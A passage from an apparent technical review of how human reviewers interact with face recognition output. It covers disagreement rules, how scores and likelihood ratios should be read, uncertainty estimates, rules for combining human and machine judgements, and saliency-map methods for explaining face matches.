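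The second experiment always showed "match" or "mismatch" and let 77 people ask for the similarity score behind it. They did so on 12.6% of pairs, more often when the system was wrong (19.9%) than when it was right (12.0%). But correct results were so much more common that nearly nine in ten requests still concerned a correct one. People who had asked for the score were less likely to accept the system's answer, and they were less accurate when that answer was right. People seem to ask for the answer when they are undecided and for the score when they doubt the answer, and seeing the score doesn't seem to resolve that doubt.

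In the third experiment, reviewers no longer chose when to see the system's answer. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without help, 40 with the answer on the screen from the start, and 40 under a rule that showed the answer only if it contradicted their own, after which they could change their minds. Participants were more accurate with either form of help than without. They got 93.17% of pairs right under the disagreement rule, slightly more than the 92.5% the system got alone. No other arrangement in the three experiments had an average above the system's. However, the rule was not significantly better overall than showing the answer from the start.

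The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report are easier to compare as counts per 10,000 decisions:

| | Answer shown at once | Answer shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects a correct result | 558 | 401 |
| Reviewer accepts a wrong result on the screen | 212 | 90 |
| Reviewer has already made the system's mistake and sees no warning | – | 192 |
| **All errors** | **770** | **683** |

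A system working alone would make 750 errors.

Reviewers repeated an error of the system in 2.82% of decisions under the disagreement rule, against 2.12% when the answer was visible from the start. Overreliance on a displayed answer fell from 2.12% of decisions to 0.9% (second row), but in another 1.92% the reviewer's first answer was the same as the system's wrong one, so nothing appeared on the screen (third row). Total accuracy was still higher under the rule because people rejected fewer correct results. However, they caught significantly fewer of the system's mistakes, 62% against 72%, though each of these two rates comes from only 258 decisions.

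On the pairs that the system got wrong, reviewers' first answers were more accurate than their final ones. They were right on 74% of these pairs before seeing the system's answer, but gave up about one in six of those right answers after seeing that the system disagreed. A deployer could try to preserve them by sending disagreements to a second reviewer, who sees neither answer, instead of back to the first. None of the three experiments tested that.

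The confidence ratings suggest that people can switch to the system's correct answer without being convinced that it is right. Participants who kept a correct answer when the system contradicted them were more confident than those who ended up wrong, but participants who switched from a wrong answer to the system's correct one were not.

### Errors that reviewer and system share

A disagreement rule compares two answers. If a pair is non-mated and both the reviewer and the system call it a match, the answers are identical, just as they are when both correctly recognise a mated pair. The comparison contains nothing that could tell these cases apart. The share of decisions in which an error passes without warning is

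$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{system wrong}) \times P(\text{reviewer wrong} \mid \text{system wrong})$$

In the experiment by Kokje and colleagues, the system was wrong in 7.5% of cases, and reviewers' first answers were also wrong in 25.6% of those, so both were wrong in 1.92% of all cases. When the system was right, reviewers' first answers were wrong only 10.6% of the time. If reviewers' mistakes had been unrelated to the system's, both would have been wrong in about 0.9% of cases.

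A more accurate system produces fewer false matches, but reviewers may be more likely to accept those that remain. In the study by Edakoth and colleagues, stricter thresholds left harder false matches, and unaided reviewers accepted 21% of those in the highest band. A disagreement rule would therefore have missed about one in five of those false matches, even before counting reviewers who rejected a match and then gave in when the system contradicted them.

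The overlap between human and system errors is probably different for missed matches and false matches. Carragher and Hancock compared people's accuracy on each pair with the score from the real network. On mated pairs the correlation was 0.56, so people tended to struggle where the network gave low scores. On non-mated pairs it was −0.27, so people did somewhat worse on pairs with high scores, with many exceptions. This weaker correlation is mildly encouraging for catching false matches, but it covers all non-mated pairs in the test, and the network had declared none of them a match.

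Barragan and colleagues expect false matches to be the harder case in practice, because a false non-match often has a visible cause, such as a mask, an injury or a blurred photograph. Kokje and colleagues' figures pool both types of error, so they can't show how much worse a disagreement rule would do on false matches alone.

Researchers have also had the reviewer and the system rate similarity independently and averaged their ratings with a formula, so the reviewer never sees the system's answer. Phillips and colleagues (2018) reached perfect accuracy on a difficult test by combining one forensic examiner's ratings with an algorithm's. Averaging can correct some false matches that a yes-or-no comparison would miss, because a hesitant "same" from the examiner may pull a high score below the cutoff, but it cannot correct a false match that both rate as very similar. Barragan and colleagues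 note that this work did not separate false matches from false non-matches, and they suspect that most of the gain came from people correcting false non-matches.

### The order of a candidate list

Reviewers can take the order of candidates in an identification search as a kind of answer from the system. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dror and colleagues (2012) searched a fingerprint database for unknown prints and shuffled the results before giving them to examiners. The examiners thought the order was the software's ranking, and they spent more time on whichever print was at the top. Because the order was random, the prints themselves could not explain the extra time.

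In ordinary casework, the print at the top of the list also tends to be the most similar one, which makes the influence of rank hard to separate from that of similarity. In 2004, the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield after a search of a fingerprint database. According to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, an article on automated fingerprint searches, the later review attributed the error to both confirmation bias and an unusual similarity between the prints. The article also warns of the opposite error, in which the examiner misses the right person further down the list and an offender may stay free to commit more crimes.

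### A border queue and a police search

Border staff have seconds for each decision. Fysh and Bindemann cite guidance from the European border agency Frontex under which one person is expected to watch up to seven gates, and Frontex's estimate that gates wrongly reject 5% to 10% of genuine travellers. Most people referred to staff are therefore genuine, and staff know from the referral that the gate rejected them. Howard and colleagues suspect that staff will get used to explaining rejections away, which would help an impostor whom the gate had correctly stopped. Hiding the label on the screen would achieve little. The deployer would have to send staff some travellers whom the gate had accepted as well, so that the first judgement is blind.

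Asking staff to judge every accepted traveller before seeing the result would take a lot of staff time. In the earlier example, a gate wrongly accepts about one traveller in a million. If staff disagreed with correct results as often as the volunteers in the third experiment did, a disagreement rule would trigger about 106,000 second looks for every wrong match, and might still miss the wrong match. Results from volunteers judging cropped photographs are a poor guide to the exact number, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change the conclusion.

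Kokje and colleagues say that the extra scepticism that comes with a delayed answer may be worth having at passport control, but that rejecting correct results is the bigger concern when the algorithm is far better than people. In a queue with few impostors, the concern about rejecting correct results seems stronger, which favours showing the answer at once. The case for showing it on request is weaker there, since doing so adds a step and did not improve overall accuracy in the experiment.

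A detective checking a candidate list usually has more time, and a wrong acceptance can lead to an arrest. Both favour a blind first judgement. The disagreement rule doesn't work here because a search with a threshold of zero gives the reviewer no decision to disagree with. The deployer can still hide the ranking and the scores. It can shuffle the candidates, have the reviewer record a conclusion on each one, and only then reveal the system's order. A second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's conclusions, since a human's label shifted judgements as much as a computer's did.

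This takes longer and loses some useful information when the right person is at the top of the list. It is also only partly blind, since the reviewer knows each face was listed for resembling the suspect. The software and both reviewers can still independently mistake a close enough lookalike for the suspect. For such cases, Barragan and colleagues raise the possibility that reviewers should focus on information other than the face.

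## Showing the reviewer a score or a confidence value

The simplest thing to show a reviewer alongside the system's answer is a number. A "98%" beside two faces could be the similarity score for the pair, the probability that both images show the same person, a measure of how stable the score is, or the share of test pairs the system gets right. A reviewer who mistakes one of these for another can misjudge the evidence by a factor of thousands.

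Even an arbitrary number affects people's judgement. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which 149 people compared a perpetrator's photograph with three candidates. The researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. On average, people rated a candidate's likeness to the perpetrator at 4.21 when the score was 98, 3.58 when it was 90 and 3.20 when it was 84.

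### Four numbers that look alike

Developers often rescale the raw similarity score to run from 0 to 1, which makes it look like a probability. The commercial system in *A Clinical Trial Evaluating the Efficacy of Deep Learning-Based Facial Recognition* halves the cosine and adds 0.5, so a cosine of 0 appears as 0.5. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, stretched their system's scores so that the threshold moved from 0.3 to 0.5. A raw score of 0.4 would appear as 0.70 under the first formula and 0.57 under the second. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed scores as percentages with a threshold of 60%, so the system declared a pair that was "55% similar" a non-match.

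A calibrated probability estimates how often pairs like this one are mated, meaning that both samples come from the same person. If the calibration is good, nine in ten of the pairs given 90% are mated. Calculating the probability requires scores from many pairs already known to be mated or non-mated, plus an estimate of how common mated pairs are where the system is used. A probability calibrated for an airport gate is therefore wrong for a police search unless the deployer adjusts it, even when the photographs are the same.

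The uncertainty of a score measures how much the score would vary if the network processed the same images slightly differently. A sharp photograph of a lookalike can get a high score with low uncertainty, which might mislead a reviewer who takes low uncertainty to mean that the match is probably right.

Overall accuracy is the share of test pairs that the system classifies correctly, and it depends on the proportion of pairs that come from the same person. If one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, a gate that lets everybody through is 99.9% accurate but catches no impostors. The figure is also the same for every pair, so it can't help a reviewer decide which results to doubt.

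### What a declared match is worth

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable some evidence is if two samples come from one person than if they come from two. Here the evidence is that the system declared a match, $D$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation:

$$P(\text{mated} \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \text{mated})\,P(\text{mated})}{P(D)}, \qquad P(\text{non-mated} \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid \text{non-mated})\,P(\text{non-mated})}{P(D)}$$

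Dividing the left equation by the right one cancels $P(D)$:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{mated} \mid D)}{P(\text{non-mated} \mid D)}}_{\text{odds after the match}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(D \mid \text{mated})}{P(D \mid \text{non-mated})}}_{\text{LR}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{mated})}{P(\text{non-mated})}}_{\text{prior odds}}$$

The likelihood ratio (LR) is the true match rate, which is 1 minus the false non-match rate (FNMR), divided by the false match rate (FMR). For a system that recognises 99% of mated pairs at an FMR of one in 10,000, the LR is 0.99 / 0.0001 = 9,900.

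At a passport check where one traveller in 1,000 is an impostor, the prior odds are 999 to 1 that the traveller is genuine. A declared match multiplies those odds by 9,900, to about 9.9 million to 1. Of 10 million travellers, for example, 9,990,000 are genuine and 10,000 are impostors, and the system matches about 9,890,000 of the genuine travellers and one impostor.

A declared non-match is weaker evidence. Its LR is 0.01 / 0.9999, or about 1/100, which lowers the odds that the traveller is genuine from 999:1 to about 10:1. Roughly 91% of the travellers the gate turns away are therefore genuine.

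Now suppose police search a database of 2,000,001 people, the offender is one of them, and nothing else points to anyone. The prior odds for a given candidate are 1 to 2,000,000. A declared match raises them to 9,900 to 2,000,000, or about 1 to 202, so the match has only about a 0.5% chance of being right. The search compares the photograph with two million people other than the offender, and one in 10,000 of them matches, so the offender would be among about 200 false matches.

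A reviewer who reads the LR of 9,900 as odds of 9,900 to 1 that the candidate is the offender has left out the prior odds. In court, this mistake is known as the prosecutor's fallacy. Officers deciding whether to arrest someone also need to distinguish a lead from proof. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the city's police treated candidate results as probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, instead of as leads that needed independent investigation.

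An untrained reviewer's agreement adds little. In the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues, reviewers recognised 67% of mated pairs and would have accepted about 11.4% of the false matches that pass a threshold of one in 10,000. A "same" judgement from them therefore has an LR of about 6, which raises the probability that the match is right from 0.5% to about 3%. Evidence unrelated to the face can add far more. If phone records show that the offender was one of 201 people at the scene, including the candidate, the prior odds become 1 to 200, and the same match has a 98% probability of being right. A witness's statement that the candidate looks like the offender adds less than it seems to, because a lookalike would fool the witness as well as the software.

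### When the error rates don't apply

These calculations assume that the two error rates hold for the people and images in the case. NIST found a false match rate of one in 15,000 for one demographic group and one in 50 for another. With a true match rate of 99%, these give LRs of about 15,000 and 50.

The FMR is also an estimate. Developers measure it on pairs in which the same people appear many times, so one person who resembles many others can distort thousands of comparisons. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) tested the usual way of setting a threshold on images of products, birds, landmarks and other subjects, though not faces. The real false match rate was up to 2.87 times the target. An error of that size would reduce the LR of 9,900 to about 3,450.

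An ordinary FMR is the false match rate for two people paired at random. An impostor who borrows a sibling's passport, or travels on a morphed photograph, is much more likely to match. The police example also assumes that the offender is in the database. If the chance of that is only 50%, the probability that the match is right halves, to about 0.25%.

### Using the exact score

A declared match shows only that the score was above the threshold. If the reviewer's screen also uses the exact score $s$, the LR compares how common that score is among mated and non-mated pairs:

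$$\text{LR}(s) = \frac{f(s \mid \text{mated})}{f(s \mid \text{non-mated})}$$

where $f$ is the height of each group's score distribution at $s$. This replaces the 9,900, and multiplying the two would count the same evidence twice.

The difference can be enormous. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, placed so that 99% of mated pairs and 0.01% of non-mated pairs are above the threshold. The same two examples then give:

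| Evidence | LR | Wrong matches at the passport check | Chance that the police match is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system declared a match | 9,900 | 1 in 9.9 million | 0.5% |
| The score is exactly at the threshold | 67 | 1 in 67,000 | 0.003% |
| The score is the average for mated pairs | 86 million | 1 in 86 billion | 98% |

Showing the reviewer only the word "match" hides the difference between the last two rows. But the 86 million figure depends on the bell curve being accurate far out in its tail, where test data are scarce. Twins and close lookalikes make high scores more common among non-mated pairs than a bell curve predicts, so very large LRs deserve suspicion.

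Real systems estimate the LR from data. Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues (2024), in *Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video*, used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the share of mated pairs at each score. The curve reflects how many mated and non-mated pairs the developer put in the calibration set, so that ratio has to come out again:

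$$\ln \text{LR}(s) = a + bs - \ln\frac{\text{mated pairs in the set}}{\text{non-mated pairs in the set}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the fitted position and steepness of the curve.

The choice of calibration pairs matters because the same score can mean different things for a passport photograph and a blurred video still. Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues therefore tried calibrating on pairs that matched the case in image quality and in attributes such as pose, glasses and facial expression. They also found that CodeFormer, a program that sharpens poor face images, made the likelihood ratios less reliable, so an image that looks clearer to the reviewer can be worse evidence. Non-mated calibration pairs should come from the people who could plausibly have been in the picture, whom forensic scientists call the relevant population.

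With a calibrated LR, the threshold follows from how harmful each of the two errors is, as *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition* (2013) explains for voices. If a false match is 100 times as harmful as a missed match, the system should declare a match only when the odds after the evidence exceed 100 to 1. In the police search, that requires an LR above 200 million.

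Forensic laboratories are already moving from saying "it is a match" to reporting likelihood ratios, according to *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025*. It is an open question whether seeing a likelihood ratio would help an ordinary reviewer make better decisions, because the experiments described below showed people similarity scores, verdicts or overall accuracy instead.

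### Measuring the uncertainty of a score

Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022), in *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, estimated uncertainty by running each image through the network 100 times and randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. This technique, called dropout, gives 100 slightly different templates. The standard deviation of each template entry, $\Delta_{x_i}$ or $\Delta_{y_i}$, shows how stable that entry is. For templates scaled to length 1, the uncertainty of the cosine score is then

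$$\Delta_S = \sqrt{\sum_i y_i^2\,\Delta_{x_i}^2 + \sum_i x_i^2\,\Delta_{y_i}^2}$$

With toy templates $x = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $y = (0.6, 0.8)$, the score is 0.96. If every entry has a standard deviation of 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.07. If one photograph is blurred and the entries of its template have a standard deviation of 0.10, the uncertainty rises to 0.11. To simplify the formula, Huber and colleagues assume that errors in different entries are independent.

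They also computed a "decision confidence" by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, working out how much the score's uncertainty would move the result along that curve, and subtracting this from 1. Confidence is lowest when the score is both uncertain and close to the threshold. It is not a probability, since its range depends on the curve's steepness, which they set separately for each network.

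Huber and colleagues tested both measures by removing the least certain comparisons. The system made fewer errors on the rest for three face recognition networks and two sets of difficult photographs, though in some cases removing the worst-quality images worked better. Decision confidence picked out errors slightly better than distance from the threshold on one set of photographs, and clearly better on the other, which included artificially degraded images.

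However, the errors in this test were false non-matches. The researchers fixed the threshold at an FMR of 0.1% and measured how many mated pairs the system missed. Blur and odd poses cause many such misses, and dropout can detect the resulting instability. The results do not show that the method flags a false match between two clear photographs of similar people. The test also did not involve any reviewers.

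### What reviewers do with a number

Kokje and colleagues tested three features of a system's advice in separate experiments. They used FaceNet, the same network as in their work on showing answers on request. It was right on about 93% of pairs.

In the first experiment, 94 students judged 192 pairs in four blocks, one of them without advice. In the other three, the screen gave the system's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown, although the advice came from the same network throughout. Advice significantly improved people's performance when the stated accuracy was 95% or unknown, but not when it was 70%. The three blocks with advice did not differ significantly from one another. There was weak evidence that people accepted more wrong advice when they believed the system was 95% accurate and rejected more correct advice when they believed it was 70% accurate, but only 14 pairs came with wrong advice.

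The second experiment varied the proportion of non-mated pairs. Its 78 participants judged blocks of 40 pairs in which 50%, 10% or 5% were non-mated, and were not told the proportion. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people were more inclined to answer "same" when non-mated pairs were rare. A 5% block contained only two non-mated pairs, and the system was wrong on one of them. The experiment is therefore too small to establish how often reviewers at a real gate would miss an impostor.

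In the third experiment, all 75 participants saw "match" or "mismatch" beside each pair, and for half of the 160 pairs they also saw the similarity score as a percentage. They answered on a six-step scale from "definite mismatch" to "definite match". Showing the score raised accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, or about one more correct answer in every 88 pairs, and made people more certain of their answers. The gain in accuracy came entirely from pairs on which the system was right. When the system was wrong, people were slightly less accurate with the score, though the difference was not significant.

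Yet the percentages could have helped reviewers catch more errors. Most of the wrong results had scores close to the threshold, so reviewers could have paid extra attention to those pairs. Kokje and colleagues suggest that the percentage instead increased people's trust in the verdict next to it.

Mueller and colleagues tested the score and the verdict separately, showing one group of 54 Londoners only the score and another group of 56 only the verdict. Both groups judged 160 pairs, 16 of them non-mated, first without help and then with it. The researchers explained the range of scores and the threshold to the group that saw scores, and told both groups that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The system was right on every pair in this test.

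Sensitivity ($d'$) was almost the same in both groups, and help improved it by a similar amount. The criterion ($c$) differed, with people who saw only verdicts leaning more towards "same". This tendency had already affected their unaided answers in the first quarter of the experiment. People who saw scores also changed their certainty less when a score was near the threshold, while those who saw verdicts became equally confident about clear and borderline pairs.

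Mueller and colleagues recommend always giving reviewers the score. Their results support showing the score without a verdict, which is different from showing it alongside one. Their evidence on catching false matches is indirect, because the system made no false matches.

In a pilot study, Ng (2024), *Optimizing face-matching with artificial intelligence (AI) through trust calibration*, found that showing scores did harm. 32 students judged 40 difficult pairs, and half of the students saw a dissimilarity score but no verdict. The students with scores had a significantly lower $d'$. They got 59.7% of non-mated pairs and 64.7% of mated pairs right, compared with 68.4% and 67.5% for the others, although the differences in plain accuracy were not significant. The network performed poorly on these images. Given one mated and one non-mated pair, it would rate the mated pair as more alike only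 74% of the time. The students also had only brief instructions on what the scores meant.

Ng then tested whether scores help people trust a system only when it is right. Thirty-six people saw "same" or "different" labels, with and without a dissimilarity score, and rated their trust in each label.

| Label on a mated pair | Accuracy with score | Accuracy without score | Trust with score | Trust without score |
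|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.8% | 85.1% | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Wrong | 55.2% | 57.0% | 45.8 | 45.6 |

Trust, rated from 0 to 100, fell by more than 20 points when the label was wrong, but showing the score made no significant difference to trust or accuracy. The score was unlikely to help reviewers spot the wrong labels, because Ng had put them on the mated pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores, so the score supported the wrong label. Ng also left non-mated pairs out of the analysis, so the experiment covers only false non-matches.

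Together, these experiments give little reason to expect that a percentage beside a verdict will help reviewers catch false matches. A score without a verdict, accompanied by a clear explanation of the threshold, is more promising if the system is accurate.

### Combining judgements by accuracy or confidence

When independent ratings are averaged, as in the earlier work with forensic examiners, reviewers don't have to interpret a number. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested when averaging helps, after rescaling a network's similarity scores to match the range of people's ratings. Averaging helped when the person and the network were about equally accurate, and did harm when the person was much less accurate than the network. They therefore also tried averaging the two only when the gap in accuracy was small enough, and using the network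 alone otherwise.

| Test | Network alone | Averaged with every person | Selective rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 pairs, 73 people | 0.947 | 0.962 | 0.969 |
| 20 harder pairs, 184 people | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

Accuracy is measured as on the proficiency test for examiners and super-recognisers, where guessing scores 0.5. In the first test, someone who scored 0.855 could still improve the result of a network that scored 0.947. But about a quarter of the people made the result worse than the network's own, and in the second test averaging with everyone lowered accuracy overall. Phillips and colleagues found the best cut-off for how far below the network a person could score, 0.092 in one test and 0.188 in the other, from the same answers they used to measure the gain. A deployer would need to test its own reviewers and software before choosing a cut-off.

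*Tackling Face Verification Edge Cases* (Knoche and Rigoll, 2023) describes a rule for choosing between the person's answer and the system's for each pair of faces. If the system's certainty is at least 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1, its answer stands. Below that, the person's answer replaces it if the person's certainty is above 0.11 and exceeds the system's by at least 0.05. Sixty volunteers supplied the human judgements without seeing the system's answers.

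Knoche and Rigoll applied the rule to three networks on four sets of 6,000 pairs each, which varied in age, pose, image quality or masks. Accuracy rose in eleven of the twelve combinations and stayed the same in the other. The largest gain was for one network on masked faces, from 73.53% to 75.88%. People decided 1,871 pairs to produce that gain, which is about 141 more correct answers. With the best of the three networks on the same faces, people decided 325 pairs for a net gain of about three correct answers. Under this rule, each additional correct answer therefore takes more human decisions as the system improves.

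The rule can also miss the false matches that are hardest to catch. It uses a person's answer only when the system's certainty is low, so if a lookalike produces a high score and high certainty, the false match stands even if the person has seen that these are two different people.

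## Highlighting the image regions behind a match

A similarity score doesn't show the reviewer which parts of two faces raised the score. With an accurate saliency map, the reviewer could see that a match depends on the nose and mouth, for example, or on glasses that both people are wearing.

Developers can map the image regions behind a match by covering parts of the photographs and seeing how the match score changes, by tracing the score back through the network, or by building a different network that compares faces piece by piece.

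### Why classifier maps don't fit face comparison

Researchers developed most saliency methods for image classifiers, which take one image and score each of a fixed set of labels, such as "bear" or "elephant". Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from a late layer of the network that holds a coarse grid of numbers for the image. It calculates how strongly each cell affects the score for "bear", then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

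A face comparison system scores a pair of templates rather than assigning a label to one image, so the importance of a region in one photograph depends on the other photograph. A broad nose may raise the score against one face and lower it against another, and a map made from a single image can't show both effects.

In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) adapted Grad-CAM to explain the similarity score instead of a label. The adapted version came last of the nine methods they tested on pairs of faces.

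Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, found one likely reason. Grad-CAM treats each cell of the grid as depending only on the pixels beneath it. They worked out which pixels influence each cell in face recognition networks of different depths. In a shallow network, the cells mostly depended on fixed local areas. In deeper ones, cells along the top edge depended on the centre of the face, so Grad-CAM would colour the top of the picture for information from the middle.

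### Covering parts of the face

Covering a region and comparing the photographs again shows how much that region mattered. The method only requires submitting images and reading scores, so it also works on a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

In this example with invented scores, a system gives photographs of two different people a score of 0.60, which is above its threshold of 0.50, so it wrongly declares a match. Someone then covers the first photograph one region at a time and compares each altered version with the original second photograph.

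| Region covered | New score | Effect of the region on the score | Colour on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nose | 0.40 | +0.20 | Similar |
| Mouth | 0.48 | +0.12 | Similar |
| Forehead | 0.60 | 0 | None |
| Eyes | 0.68 | −0.08 | Dissimilar |

*Bridging Human Concepts and Computer Vision for Explainable Face Verification* (2024) describes a method that removes named face parts and tracks how the match score changes. If the score falls when the noses are removed, they were helping the match, and if it rises when the eyes are removed, they were counting against it. The method removes the parts one at a time, then cumulatively, and averages the two resulting maps.

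Knoche, Teepe and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Model-Agnostic Similarity and Confidence in Face Verification*, use small squares instead of named parts. Their method, xFace, slides a black square across both photographs in steps of five pixels, and repeats this with squares 7, 14 and 28 pixels wide. For each square size, the map is

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i - d_0)\,m_i$$

where $d_0$ is the original distance between the faces (1 minus the cosine similarity), $d_i$ is the distance with the square in position $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for pixels under the square and 0 elsewhere. The method averages the maps for the three sizes, giving small squares more weight per pixel, and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Because of that rescaling, strong colour on a map doesn't mean that a region had a large effect on the score.

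Knoche, Teepe and colleagues checked xFace by copying parts of one face onto the other. The map marked the copied parts as similar, though less clearly when only one eye and the mouth were copied. It also changed with the size and colour of the squares, which have nothing to do with the faces.

CorrRISE, the method that Lu and colleagues developed, covers several places at once:

1. It generates 1,000 masks, each with ten black squares of 30 × 30 pixels placed at random on the 112 × 112 image.
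2. It applies each mask to the first photograph, compares the result with the untouched second photograph and records the score.
3. For each pixel, it calculates the correlation between the pixel's visibility and the score across all 1,000 masks.
4. Pixels with a positive correlation form the similarity map, and pixels with a negative one form the dissimilarity map.
5. It repeats the process with the masks on the second photograph.

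The method masks one photograph at a time because the network might otherwise find two masked faces alike just because both have masks.

The invented example can show what the correlations do. Suppose each mask covers two of the four regions, and their effects simply add up. The six possible masks give these scores:

| Regions covered | Score |
|---|---|
| Nose and mouth | 0.28 |
| Nose and forehead | 0.40 |
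| Nose and eyes | 0.48 |
| Mouth and forehead | 0.48 |
| Mouth and eyes | 0.56 |
| Forehead and eyes | 0.68 |

The score averages 0.57 when the nose is visible and 0.39 when a mask covers it. The correlation between a region's visibility and the score is +0.75 for the nose, +0.32 for the mouth, −0.32 for the forehead and −0.75 for the eyes.

The forehead had no effect when covered alone, but now it counts as dissimilar. Each mask covers the same amount of the face, so a mask that covers the forehead leaves more of the nose and mouth visible, which raises the score. The real method has a milder version of this problem, because a square that lands on the background can't also land on the face. That may be why its dissimilarity maps often highlight the background. Zhang and Günther call such highlighting incorrect where the background doesn't influence the template.

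### Tracing the score back through the network

Huber, Luu and colleagues (2023) present xSSAB in *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation*. The method starts from the templates and needs access to the network's internals, but it requires only one forward and one backward pass per image.

If both templates have unit length, the cosine score is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, $a_k = x_k y_k$. xSSAB divides the threshold $t$ equally among the $N$ entries. An entry counts toward a match if its product is at least $t/N$, and against one otherwise.

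For example, the toy templates (2, 1, 2) and (2, −2, 1) have a cosine of 0.44. Scaling both to length 1 and multiplying them entry by entry gives 0.44, −0.22 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.5 split equally across the three entries is 0.17 each, so the first and third entries support a match because their products are above 0.17, and the second opposes it because its product is below.

xSSAB then keeps only the supporting entries and calculates a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much their total would change if the pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large gradients form the similarity map. The opposing entries give a dissimilarity map in the same way. The method subtracts the second map from the first and blurs the result so that it looks less fragmented.

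Gradients describe only tiny changes. They can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels or vanish on the way back through the layers, which makes the map noisy. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, propose a remedy called FGGB. It calculates a separate gradient map $G_k$ for each template entry, scales all of these maps to the same overall strength and adds them with weights:

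$$M = \sum_{k=1}^{N} G_k\left(a_k - \frac{t}{N}\right)$$

The weights in the toy example are 0.28, −0.39 and 0.06. An important entry therefore strongly influences the map even if its gradients were faint.

FAME, the method Zhang and Günther propose, uses gradients to alter the photograph itself. In each of 500 small steps, it changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the similarity score. The pixels that have changed most by the end form the similarity map. For a dissimilarity map, the method raises the score instead. Unlike xSSAB and FGGB, it doesn't need a threshold. It is slow, although Zhang and Günther report that taking fewer, larger steps has little effect on the quality of the maps. They have doubts about dissimilarity maps in general, because people find it hard to say which regions of two different faces should be the most dissimilar.

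### Networks that compare faces piece by piece

All of these methods reconstruct a decision after the network has made it. Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, built a network whose score is already a sum of comparisons between small parts. Their RRFNet-28 cuts a face into 33 overlapping patches of 28 × 28 pixels and converts each into its own list of numbers, $f_i$, without seeing the rest of the face. The template $F$ is the average of these lists. If $A$ and $B$ are the two photographs and $K$ is the number of patches in each, the cosine score becomes

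$$S = \frac{1}{K^2\,\|F^A\|\,\|F^B\|}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} f_i^A \cdot f_j^B$$

Each term is the contribution of one pair of patches, 1,089 in all. Adding up the terms for each patch gives a map that accounts for the whole score. RRFNet-56 does the same with five patches of 56 × 56 pixels.

This design loses little or no accuracy. The table compares it with ArcFace trained on the same photographs. Accuracy is the average over seven test sets, and the last column gives the time to process one pair on an ordinary processor.

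| System | Accuracy | Training time | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, no map | 95.1% | 17 hours | 0.11 s |
| ArcFace with xSSAB | 95.1% | 17 hours | 0.52 s |
| ArcFace with xFace | 95.1% | 17 hours | 61 s |
| RRFNet-56 | 95.5–95.7% | 49 hours | 0.21 s |
| RRFNet-28 | 95.0–95.2% | 81 hours | 0.29 s |

xFace is slow because it runs the network 2,260 times for one explanation. Even on a graphics processor, Huber and colleagues measured about 12.5 seconds per pair for xFace, compared with 0.24 for xSSAB. A detective could wait that long, but a border gate could not. CorrRISE needs about 2,000 passes at its default setting. A deployer can add xFace or CorrRISE to an existing product, whereas RRFNet has to replace the network.

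An earlier design, xCos, also reports similarities for patches and takes only 0.09 seconds. But its network uses the whole image to describe each patch, so the label "nose" on a patch may be misleading, a problem that RRFNet avoids.

In RRFNet, a patch of one face is still often most similar to a different part of the other face. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of photographs of public figures, only 46% of patches in mated pairs were most similar to the patch in the same position on the other photograph. When one face was in profile, the share fell to 20%. A map that adds up all the comparisons for a patch doesn't show which part of the other face the patch resembled.

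Ozturk and colleagues also trained networks that each used only one patch of the image. With a patch from the centre of the face, a quarter of the image, accuracy on LFW was 99.72%, compared with 99.82% for the whole image. Different parts of a face therefore contain much of the same information about identity. This is a problem for methods that cover one region at a time, because the score may barely change if the visible regions can make up for the hidden one.

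Fingerprints are better suited than faces to comparisons that a person can inspect. *IFViT* (2024) describes a network that links corresponding points in two prints, so an examiner could check each link, whereas a face map shows only coloured areas.

### Testing whether a map is faithful

Different methods can highlight different regions of the same pair of images, and nobody can tell by looking which map is right. In one search result that Lu and colleagues examined, CorrRISE and xFace highlighted the top candidate's nose and beard, xSSAB highlighted the eyebrows, and FGGB highlighted the nose.

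A basic check is to replace the network's learned parameters with random ones. If a method still produces a plausible map, it is probably just highlighting the middle of the face. CorrRISE passed this check because its maps became meaningless.

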